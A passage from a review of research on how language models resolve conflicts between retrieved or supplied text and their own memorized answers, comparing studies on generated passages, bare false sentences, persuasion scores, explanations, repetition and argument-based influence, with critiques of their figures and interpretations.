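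On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the questions correctly when only the generated passage was right, but only 17.7% when only the retrieved passage was right. It had answered every question in the second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. The other models showed the same pattern, and the preference for generated passages remained when a different model had written them.

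Tan and colleagues tested whether models favor generated passages because those passages match what the model already believes. They used questions where the retrieved passage, the generated passage and the model's own answer all differed. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 took the generated answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved answer 12.9%, and its own answer 0.9%. They conclude that agreement with memory is not the main cause. But the retrieved answer was always right, so the model's own answer was nearly always wrong, and the model may not have been confident in it. The test therefore provides little evidence about facts that a model knows well.

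They found better support for two other causes. One was similarity to the question. On TriviaQA, generated passages had a word overlap with the question of 0.37, against 0.18 for real ones, and the preference for generated passages was stronger where this gap was larger. A passage that repeats the question's wording states its answer plainly, while a real one may require the reader to recognize a synonym or make an inference. Similarity could also have helped the generated passages in Xie and colleagues' study, since ChatGPT wrote them to support a claim phrased much like the question.

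The other cause was completeness. Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages, then cut them off at the length of the retrieved ones, keeping only questions where the different versions were about equally similar to the question. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer about seven times as often as the retrieved passage's when the generated passage was complete, and about three times as often when it was cut off. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of in the middle made almost no difference, so losing content mattered more than stopping mid-sentence. Similarly, when Xie and colleagues split the evidence ChatGPT had favored on StrategyQA into separate facts, ChatGPT switched to the side that was still whole in 38.2% of cases.

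Later work has qualified the preference for generated text. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which accuracy outweighed this preference on factual questions. In its own tests, models read retrieved documents that various methods had shortened or rewritten. Documents rewritten by a language model seemed to have an advantage, but it disappeared when the compared documents had kept the answer equally often. This suggests that models prefer text that states the answer clearly and completely, whoever wrote it.

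### The method on a larger scale

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ConflictBank*, applied the generation method to 2.9 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. They replaced the answer in each fact with another of the same type and had Llama-3-70B write a supporting passage in the style of Wikipedia, a news report or a book. After automatic checks, 553,117 questions remained. The results for twelve open models matched those of Xie and colleagues. Every model's memorization ratio was below 50% when it saw only a contrary passage and above 50% when it also saw a passage for the original answer.

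With two passages, larger models in the same family changed their answers more often than smaller ones, whereas with swapped names they changed them less often. A model that reads more carefully may be better at detecting a mismatch and also more likely to accept a passage that has none.

*ConflictBank* also shows how hard it is to build a real contradiction. Besides plain misinformation, Su and colleagues included passages set in the future and passages about a different person with the same name. In their example, the question is which award Anne Hathaway received, and the model's own answer is an Emmy. One passage has her winning a Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, in 2033, and another is about a different Anne Hathaway, who is a writer. Neither contradicts the Emmy. Models followed these two kinds of passage more readily than misinformation, and the researchers concluded that subtle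 conflicts confuse models more. A simpler explanation is that the question had become ambiguous. When they added the year or a description of the person to the question, Llama-3-70B's ratio fell from 67.5% to 8.3%, as it should when the question is clearer. Even the misinformation passage doesn't rule out the Emmy, because an actress can win both an Emmy and a Hugo.

### Newer models

The direct comparison of swapped and generated passages still rests mainly on models from 2023, but some researchers have reused Xie and colleagues' data. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, on their questions in several languages. On average, the models stuck to their own answer 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA, so they too were highly receptive to generated passages and more resistant on questions that require reasoning.

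*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) points out a drawback of reusing the data: the stored "memory" answers are those GPT-4 gave when Xie and colleagues built the dataset, and a newer model may answer differently. If it does, the passage may not contradict the model's own answer, and following the passage would wrongly look like persuasion. The study therefore first tests each model on each question without the passage.

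Name swapping is also still in use. *FIDES* (2026) builds one of its test sets with the 2021 method of Longpre and colleagues, and for two others it has GPT-4 change only the answer in a passage. The researchers checked by hand that the passages read fluently near the change, but the rest of each passage can still point to the old answer.

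## How often models follow a single unsupported sentence

The passages that Xie and colleagues generated were coherent and appeared to support their claims, but a sentence can be coherent without offering any support. In a May 2026 preprint, Jeripity Venkata gave five models a single unsupported sentence that contradicted a fact, and most of the models followed it almost every time.

### One sentence and five models

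The test used 450 PopQA questions in three equal groups, sorted by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Subjects in the least popular group had 27 to 373 views, and those in the most popular group had 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program picked another answer of the same type at random, such as a different director for a film, and wrote it into a plain statement. The models then answered the question in five settings:

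- Sentence alone: the prompt contains the sentence and then the question.
- Reminder: the prompt tells the model what it answered earlier, then gives the sentence and the question.
- Own answer first: the conversation shows the question and the model's own answer. The user then writes that a new source disagrees, gives the sentence and asks again.
- Own knowledge: the prompt warns that the text may contain errors and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge.
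- Document only: the prompt tells the model to answer only from the text.

The sentence-alone and reminder settings used all 450 questions, the own-answer-first setting used 444, and the own-knowledge and document-only settings used 100. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no text in the prompt, then the percentage for which it gave the sentence's answer.

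| Model | Right unaided | Sentence alone | Reminder | Own answer first | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

In the document-only setting, all five models followed the sentence 100% of the time.

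One weakness of the study is that it also counted questions a model got wrong unaided, but ignorance doesn't explain most of the result. In the reminder setting, GPT-5.5 adopted the sentence's answer on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own, and Claude did so on 93.2%.

Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about 14 points less often when their own answer was already in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to a model treating its own earlier words as a commitment, but a reminder written by the user as one more claim. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 switched less often when it could see its first answer. However, only the version that began with the model's own answer announced that a source disagreed, which may have alerted the model to the conflict.

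DeepSeek followed the unsupported sentence least often of the five models, on 53.4% of the questions, but it kept its own answer on only about 21%. The other 25.5% of its replies matched neither answer.

### Well-known facts

When the sentence appeared alone, popularity made almost no difference, except for Llama. When the models had given their own answers first, four of the five resisted more on well-known facts. The table gives the rates in that setting, in percent.

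| Model | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

In a regression on the same data, each roughly 2.7-fold rise in page views cut the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect for Gemini was weak and disappeared under some ways of counting the replies that matched neither answer. Jeripity Venkata also used a fact's edit history on Wikidata as a sign of how consistently the training data had recorded it, but edit history had no effect beyond that of popularity. PopQA contains mostly stable facts, though, so this is weak evidence about facts that change.

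Some of the resistance came from absurd sentences. One named an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to a director who died in 1954. Llama's resistance on well-known facts was smaller but still significant after Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which it had resisted the sentence alone.

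The preprint's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's following rate on well-known facts as 94.6%. The correct figure is 71.0%, and 94.6% is the rate for the least popular facts. The mistake seems confined to the text, since the rates by popularity average out to the overall rates. Some citations are also wrong. For example, one of the four contradictions the preprint sets out to resolve is between Xie and colleagues and a study credited to other authors, but the reference number for that study belongs to Xie and colleagues' own paper.

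Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they put models in three different situations. When a model sees only a contradicting text, the quality of that text should matter most. When the model's own answer is also present, how well it knows the fact should matter most. When the prompt says which source to use, that instruction should outweigh everything else, an idea that builds on Sun and colleagues' work on tasks. The experiment supports the claims about knowledge and instructions, but it didn't vary the quality of the text, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. The sentence alone worked about as well as Xie and colleagues' generated passages, which suggests that models can follow a text even when its quality is low.

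The study also has only one author, used only short questions with one-line answers, and relied on a program that can miss short surnames. But it is one of the few to report how often recent commercial models follow a bare sentence.

### Why a high rate is hard to interpret

If Claude follows a bare sentence 99.1% of the time, adding reasons and sources can raise the rate by at most 0.9 points. An experiment comparing bare and supported sentences on this model, with these prompts, would find almost no effect of evidence, even if the model were highly sensitive to it.

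When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced bare sentences with fluent passages, the gain was largest where models had followed the bare sentences least often. GPT-2 medium, a small, older model, followed the sentence 94% of the time and the passage 95%. The base version of Qwen3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, followed the sentence 39% of the time and the passage 97%. A test of evidence therefore needs cases where models often don't follow a bare sentence, such as when the text contradicts a well-known fact and the model has already given its own answer. Researchers can also measure the probability of each answer, which may change even when the model's answer stays the same.

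A high rate may also reflect obedience. A prompt that states a fact and then asks about it looks like a reading exercise, and a model that treats it as one will give the stated answer whatever it believes. The own-knowledge setting supports this explanation. When asked what it knew, Claude followed the sentence only 7.6% of the time, although the same sentence was in the prompt, so its own answer was evidently still available. If the sentence had convinced Claude, it would presumably have given the stated answer there too.

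The comparison doesn't show how much of the 99.1% was obedience, because the own-knowledge prompt also warned that the text might contain errors. That warning is a reason to trust the sentence less, so a model that had believed the sentence might reasonably have stopped believing it. Neither prompt was simply a request for the true answer.

The low rates in the own-knowledge setting also need careful reading, because they appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer. The breakdown by popularity implies that Claude followed the sentence on 5 of the 100 questions, which matches the reported 7.6% only if about 34 such replies were excluded. The same arithmetic for Gemini gives 6 questions on which it followed the sentence and about 49 replies that gave neither answer. So the instruction usually stopped these models from following the sentence, but it led them back to a remembered answer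 less often than the reported rates suggest. When a model doesn't know a fact, giving neither answer may well be the best reply.

DeepSeek and Llama often followed the sentence even when told not to. They may have been persuaded, or they may be worse at following instructions.

Wu and colleagues used wording that comes closer to asking for the truth. They gave GPT-4 documents with altered answers under three prompts. The strict prompt told it to use only the document, the standard one told it to answer from the retrieved text, and the loose one allowed "reasonable judgment based on what you know". Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often than under the strict one, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. This suggests that a strict instruction can hide a model's ability to weigh a text against what it knows.

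### Implausible claims and confident models

Wu and colleagues also measured how the claim and the model's confidence affect how often a model follows the text. For questions with numerical answers, such as drug doses, they multiplied the true figure by factors from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years by up to a century. For names and places, they asked GPT-4o for slight, significant and comical changes, such as changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They put the altered answers into real documents, so each text contained more than a bare assertion.

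Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o first gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the medical reference gave 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45, but kept 20 when the document had 3, 12 or 300. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since a claim that was very unlikely beforehand needs stronger support. But it also means models are most likely to adopt small errors like the 45 mg dose, which a reader would be least likely to notice. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the false answer 30% less often than GPT-4o.

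Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer, which they could obtain for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. The rate at which models followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in that probability, depending on the subject. So a model with confidence near 100% was only 10 to 45 points less likely to follow the document than one with confidence near zero.

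Part of the reason may be that token probability is a poor guide to confidence. Llama-3 gave its answers an average probability of 73% but was right only 23% of the time. On Olympic records, GPT-4o averaged 50% but was right 63% of the time. With a measure this noisy, even a model that weighed its confidence perfectly might show a weak relationship.

### Scores for persuasion and susceptibility

A following rate counts only whether the final answer changed. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score measures how much one text shifts those probabilities for one question:

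persuasion score of text c on question q = sum over all answers a of p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when the text comes before the question, and p(a | q) is its probability without that particular text. (Strictly, p(a | q) is an average over all the texts under consideration.) The score is 0 if the text changes nothing. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many texts:

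susceptibility score of question q = sum over all texts c of p(c) × persuasion score of c on q

where p(c) is the probability of each text. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) describes this as how much the answers differ, on average, before and after the model reads an additional text.

Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and a text asserts B.

| Probability of B before the text | Probability of B after the text | Persuasion score |
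|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2.38 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 1% | 0.46 |

The model ends up choosing B in both of the first two rows, so both would count the same in a following rate, but the score is much higher for the model that had been sure of A. One weakness of the score is that it ignores the direction of the change. In the last row, the text backfired and left the model almost certain of A, yet the score is close to that of a text that succeeded. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a text moves the model's answers toward a chosen target.

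Du and colleagues applied their scores to Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. For each of 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, they used 50 real names and 50 invented by GPT-4. The texts were single sentences, some plain ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), some with "Definitely" in front, and some negated.

Adding "Definitely" made a sentence more persuasive on yes-or-no questions but rarely on open ones. The researchers suggest that this effect may come only from an association between the words "definitely" and "yes", so it may not be a sign of gullibility, even though a more confident assertion contains no extra evidence. Negated sentences moved the answers more than plain ones on some questions and less on others, with no consistent pattern.

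The 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible on real names than on invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Because Pythia's training text is public, the researchers could also count how often a name and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other. Pairs that appeared more often had lower susceptibility, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. The clearest pattern was in the maximum scores, as very familiar facts were rarely very susceptible, while obscure ones ranged from low to high. A model may know an obscure fact well, so a fact's popularity is only a rough estimate of how strongly the model holds its prior answer.

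Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether models keep a country's true capital more often when the country appears more often in a large mixed collection of text. They found a clear effect in 17 of 31 models. Pythia-2.8B kept the true capital 18% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 80% for the most common tenth. For Qwen3-14B, both rates were below 3%. One possible reason some models showed no clear effect is that newer models have seen so much text that they know even rare countries well. Another is that the word counts poorly match these models' training data.

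### Whether models defend wrong answers harder

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that strong models keep their wrong answers more often than their correct ones when passages contradict them. They sorted questions by whether a model's own answer was right, then gave it three passages supporting a different answer, which was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's memorization ratio, which measures how often it kept its own answer rather than taking the passages' answer, was 18.1% for correct answers and 50.7% for wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the ratios were 19.6% and 39.4%. If models hold well-known facts more firmly, the opposite should usually happen, since models are more likely to know popular facts.

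Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. But only a few of the eight models showed the pattern. In 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio was higher for correct answers, although often by only a few points. On Natural Questions, it was higher for wrong answers only in ChatGPT and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

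Jeripity Venkata predicted the same effect but didn't find it. In the reminder setting, Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and on 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference, though three of them followed the sentence so often that there was little room for a difference.

Wu and colleagues' results, which include a version of the same ChatGPT model, also point the other way. They report that GPT-3.5 had a memorization ratio of 27% when its answer was right and the document false, and 6% when its answer was wrong and the document true. All six models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. That gap is partly due to the false documents, whose absurd figures were easy to reject. But this can't explain why GPT-3.5 gave up its wrong answers so readily in this test and so reluctantly in the other.

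Scoring may explain Jin and colleagues' result. ChatGPT gives wordy answers, and on Natural Questions only 25.8% of its unaided answers matched the reference exactly, although on average they contained 59.8% of the reference's words. If Jin and colleagues counted only exact matches as right, many of the "wrong" answers that ChatGPT defended were correct but longer than the reference. After ChatGPT read true passages, its replies contained on average 39.2% of the words of its old answer and 62.6% of the words of the true one. These add up to more than 100%, so the two answers must sometimes have overlapped. On balance, the evidence suggests that models give up wrong answers at least as easily as right ones, as one would expect, but nobody has rerun Jin and colleagues' test with scoring that allows for long answers.

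### The wording of the claim and the question

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts from PopQA and phrased a false claim about each in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. Some stated the claim flatly, and others presented it as hearsay, a guess, an order to remember it or a remark to a child. The researchers tested 18 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and kept 16 for the analysis.

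After each statement, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They asked both because models tend to favor "no", and they counted a model as following the claim only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They used only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly beforehand. Their measure is the share of replies that follow the claim among those that match either the claim or the true answer, which equals 1 minus the memorization ratio.

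They then ranked the 19 wordings for each model and compared the average ranks with chance.

| More persuasive than average | Less persuasive than average |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be...") |
| Orders ("Remember that...") | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes...") |
| Formal language | Weak claims ("might be") |
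| Appeals to an authority | Questions ("Isn't London...?") |
| Suppositions ("Suppose London is...") | |
| Emotional appeals | |

Some of these differences make sense. A speaker who says "might be" offers less evidence than one who is sure, and a counterfactual doesn't claim that London is the capital. "Suppose" asks the model to accept a premise, so a model that answers "London" is cooperating with the user and may not have changed its view. But an order to remember a false claim, or a childish tone, adds no evidence, and models followed these wordings more often than most others. The ranking measures how often models went along with a sentence for any reason, including reasons unrelated to evidence.

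Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the claims less than smaller ones. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models relied more on memory. Training models to follow instructions had less consistent effects. It usually made models in the 2026 wording study less likely to accept a claim, but it made Qwen3-8B 18.1 points more likely to accept one. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, this training raised reliance on memory by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models.

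The form of the question can matter more than any of this. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for a capital in question-and-answer form after a false sentence, it never gave the true capital. When they had it complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of [the country] is" after the same false claim, it gave the true capital 95.0% of the time.

Some of the smallest models may only have been copying the city named in the sentence. When the sentence said that a city was *not* the capital, Pythia-160M still chose that city over the true capital 97% of the time, compared with 96% when the sentence said that it was. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the negation lowered the rate from 51% to 9%. Repetition also had a strong effect. When the same false sentence appeared twice, Pythia models of every size followed it 85% to 97% of the time, although the second copy added no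 evidence.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave all 31 models plain text to continue, without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. This keeps the comparison fair but makes it harder to tell how the models would respond to a user who made the claim in conversation.

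## Adding reasons to the same claim

To measure the effect of reasons, researchers need to keep the contrary answer fixed and vary only the support for it, in cases where the model often keeps its own answer. Sun and colleagues did this with five open models and GPT-5.2. They compared a real passage that contradicted the model, a version of it that explained the contradiction, and the plain passage repeated to about the length of the explained one.

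### How the test works

Sun and colleagues took their questions from two collections in which real sources disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built one for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* by pairing yes-or-no questions with web pages that argue for each side. The other, WikiContradict, contains contradictions between Wikipedia passages.

Sun and colleagues kept a question only if the model passed their strict test of belief, which required it to accept one answer under every wording and reject the other. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, passed on only 177 of about 13,700 questions, Mistral-7B on 2,893, and GPT-5.2 on 7,250. They treated the accepted answer as the model's belief, whether or not it was true, and used the passage for the other answer as the contradiction.

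The table shows the passages for one question, which asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a coastal village.

| Passage | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | Many residents have jobs related to fishing. |
| Plausible contradiction | Many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. |
| Contradiction with an explanation | Better education and nearby cities have drawn residents away from fishing and into IT, medicine and engineering. |
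| Contradiction repeated | The sentence about IT, medicine and engineering, roughly six times over. |

GPT-4o wrote the explained passages, following instructions to explain why the contrary answer was correct instead of the model's own and to keep most of the original information. In the Kodimunai example, a 22-word sentence became a passage of about 140 words.

GPT-4o also wrote a set of implausible contradictions, for which it had to break real-world knowledge or logic and remove any explanation. In one, the US Navy starts using the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, whereas the real passages give either 1892 or 1894. Another recommends motor oil for a toothache.

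The model then faced the same conflict in several tasks, which differed in the source it was supposed to use.

| Task | Instruction | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy the sentence that answers the question | That sentence |
| Context only | Answer strictly from the passage | The passage's answer |
| Own knowledge | Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | The model's own answer |
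| Both sources | Combine the passage, which may be unreliable, with what you know | Both answers |
| Two passages | Reflect both passages, one for each answer | Both answers |

Apart from copying, every task was a multiple-choice question with four options, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing. Sun and colleagues avoided free answers because a grading model's own knowledge could affect its grades. To test this, they had GPT-4o grade 50 free answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. GPT-4o marked one answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the answer accurately repeated the toothache passage.

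### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Conflict made almost no difference to copying but a large difference on the own-knowledge task. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. All five open models also kept their own answers more often when the contradiction was implausible than when it was plausible.

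The own-knowledge score counts the model's earlier answer as right, even if it was false. The plausible passages are real texts that support a real alternative answer, and sometimes both answers are defensible. One of Wan and colleagues' questions is whether coral snakes live in Africa. Only Old World coral snakes do, so a model that switched from "no" to "yes" after reading about them would have learned something true. Whether it would have disobeyed the instruction to ignore the passage is debatable, because the prompt asks for the model's own belief, and a model that found the passage convincing might now believe the new answer.

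So the fall to 33.7% includes both warranted updates and failures to follow the instruction. The partial recovery to 71.8% is easier to interpret, because it shows that GPT-5.2's answers depended on what the passage claimed. A model that adopted any claim in the prompt would have done equally badly with both kinds of passage.

By contrast, in the Jeripity Venkata test described in the previous section, GPT-5.5 followed a bare false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to answer from its own knowledge. This may mean that a real passage supporting a credible answer is much harder to ignore than a bare sentence naming a random answer. But the two tests used different models, questions and answer formats, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the text might contain errors.

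On the context-only task, models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its prior knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the passage. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap of any model, but their own results show larger gaps for Qwen2.5-7B (36 points) and Qwen2.5-14B (46 points).

### The passage with and without an explanation

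The table gives the five open models' accuracy, in percent, with plausible contradictions. A higher score means the model followed the passage more often on the context-only task and less often on the own-knowledge task.

| Model | Context only, passage alone | Context only, with explanation | Own knowledge, passage alone | Own knowledge, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
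| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

The explanation increased reliance on the passage in nine of the ten comparisons. On average, it raised context-only accuracy by 8 points and lowered own-knowledge accuracy by 14. The context-only gains are weak evidence of persuasion, since the prompt had already told the model to follow the passage, and a clearer passage is easier to follow. OLMo2-13B's scores on that task are also uninformative, because it scored only 25.9% when the passage agreed with it, about chance for four options. The own-knowledge losses are stronger evidence, because the model was supposed to ignore the passage and was less able to do so when it included an explanation.

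This effect held when Sun and colleagues gave Mistral-7B weak, neutral and strong versions of each prompt. The explanation always raised context-only accuracy and lowered own-knowledge accuracy. Even under the strongest wording ("You MUST strictly and exclusively use..."), it lowered own-knowledge accuracy from 23.1% to 8.8%. The absolute scores are less reliable. In this check, Mistral-7B scored 57.5% on the context-only task with a plausible contradiction and a neutral prompt, twice its score in the main results. It also did worse with passages that agreed with its own knowledge than with ones that contradicted it.

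An earlier version of the study, *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), concluded instead that explanations had a negligible effect on context-only tasks. Its figures appear to contain a calculation error. It reported that Mistral-7B's context-only accuracy was 46.9% with the contradicting passage and 45.3% with the explained one. The first number is the average of the 2026 scores for the agreeing and contradicting passages (65.3% and 28.5%), and the second is the average of those two scores and the score for the explained passage (42.2%). The averaging hid a gain of nearly 14 points. The same running averages reproduce the rest of the 2025 results, to within rounding.

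The 2026 version reports separate scores for its main results, but one check still uses averages reprinted from the 2025 version. In that check, Sun and colleagues reran the analysis on questions that a model always got right when the passage agreed with it, to see whether the pattern held for firm beliefs. Undoing the averaging gives Mistral-7B an own-knowledge score of about 27% with the passage alone and 4% with the explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores are about 51% and 26%. The explanation therefore seems to have worked on firmly held answers too.

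### Repeating the passage

An explained passage is longer than a plain one, and length alone might make a model rely on it more. The repeated passage controls for this, since it has the same length but no new content. On the context-only task, Sun and colleagues found that repetition worked at least as well as an explanation.

In the abstract, they say that repetition and explanations both harm tasks that require the model's own knowledge. In the discussion of the results, they write that repetition helped on context-only tasks without distracting models too much on own-knowledge ones. Both statements can be true if repetition did some harm, but less than explanations did. Their full table of scores leaves out the repeated passage, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

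If the discussion is right, this comparison offers the study's best evidence that the reasons themselves matter. Repeating a claim and explaining it both helped a model that was trying to follow the passage, but explaining it did more to draw away a model that was trying not to. An explanation can do something that a copy can't. The plain Kodimunai passage never mentions fishing, while the explained one begins by acknowledging the village's fishing past and then says that the economy has moved on. This gives the model a reason why its own answer might once have been true and no longer be. (The reason was GPT-4o's invention, and a longer version of the original passage adds that fishing is the only noticeable local industry.)

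On tasks that called for reporting both answers, repetition had a much stronger effect. Sun and colleagues sorted the errors by which answer the model left out. The table shows each type of error as a percentage of all errors in that condition, averaged over models.

| Task and contradicting passage | Gave only its own answer | Gave only the contrary answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources, passage alone | 26.1 | 32.0 | 41.9 |
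| Both sources, with explanation | 20.8 | 35.5 | 43.7 |
| Both sources, repeated | 15.3 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Two passages, passage alone | 37.4 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| Two passages, with explanation | 35.7 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Two passages, repeated | 14.6 | 48.1 | 37.4 |

When each answer had its own passage, adding an explanation for the contrary answer changed almost nothing, but repeating its passage doubled the share of errors in which the model gave only that answer. The copies added no evidence, so a reader using Bayes' rule would have ignored them. Sun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to majority bias, a preference for whichever answer appears most often. Xie and colleagues had found that models choose the majority answer when the passages on each side are different texts, which could be sensible, but here the majority consisted of one text and its copies.

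These are shares of errors, and Sun and colleagues report that repetition reduced the total number of errors, so the doubling doesn't mean that twice as many answers were one-sided. But explanations had little effect on the overall scores either. The two-passage task was scored with F1, which falls when a model omits a right answer or adds a wrong one. Adding an explanation changed F1 by less than 1 point for four of the five open models and by 3.1 points for Mistral-7B. A model that always named exactly one of the two answers would score about 67%, and none of the five scored above 61% with plausible passages. So the models generally failed to report the disagreement, which is usually the most useful thing to tell the user about a contested question.

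### Another model's answer with and without an argument

Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, found that models were less likely to follow an answer when it came with an argument than when the same answer was given alone.

Anagnostidis and Bulian used Llama 2 as an advocate that argued briefly for every option in each multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones. A second model, the judge, then answered the question after seeing the advocate's option, either alone or with the argument for it. The judges were Llama 2 itself, Mixtral and Falcon. The questions came from eight datasets and ranged from everyday common sense to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They measured influence as how often the judge gave the advocate's answer, regardless of what it would have answered alone. This measure includes some agreement that the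 advocate didn't cause, because a judge that ignored the advocate would still match it on one option per question.

Influence was generally very high, though lower on the datasets where judges did well unaided. It fell when the advocate supplied an argument. Anagnostidis and Bulian suggest that models may be able to spot flawed reasoning once they see it. But they write in the abstract that explanations sway models "irrespective of the quality of the explanation". Both can be true, since a judge might follow many bad arguments but follow bare answers even more often.

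If judges did detect flaws in the arguments, they were responding to reasons, since a bad argument for an answer should count against that answer. A judge told only "the answer is C" may suppose that the advocate knows something, but a poor argument for C is evidence that it doesn't. However, the advocate was a single 2023 model told which answer to defend, so its arguments for wrong answers may have been unusually weak. Better arguments might have raised its influence instead.

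Anagnostidis and Bulian also split the results by whether the advocate's answer was correct. Mixtral was more hesitant to follow wrong suggestions on the datasets it knew well, and they take this as a sign that it could tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. It could also have resisted those suggestions because it knew the answers, without judging the explanations. In addition, the advocate's arguments for correct answers had better sources on three datasets, where it received extra material, such as the relevant text or an example of correct reasoning, that was valid only for the correct answer.

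In a further test, Mixtral was given arguments for several options at once. It distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones better than when it was given one at a time, but was still less accurate than with no arguments. Describing the advocate as an expert or as more confident increased the advocate's influence only slightly.

### Which real paragraphs win

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They kept a page only if two models agreed on whether it supported "yes" or "no". From each page they took the most relevant stretch of up to 512 tokens. For the Llama 2 tests, this left 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words.

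They then showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", asked the question, and recorded whether it answered yes or no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported. They paired each paragraph with at least five different opposing paragraphs, in both orders, because order alone can affect the answer. The models were Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, and they were instructed to use only the text.

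The best predictor of a paragraph's win rate was how closely it matched the question, which Wan and colleagues measured with a separate model that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The match correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4. Sharing phrases with the question had a weaker effect. Readability and variety of vocabulary had none, and positive tone and the predictability of the wording had small effects that varied between models.

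Correlations can't show that relevance causes a paragraph to win, so Wan and colleagues also edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. The other edits fell into two groups:

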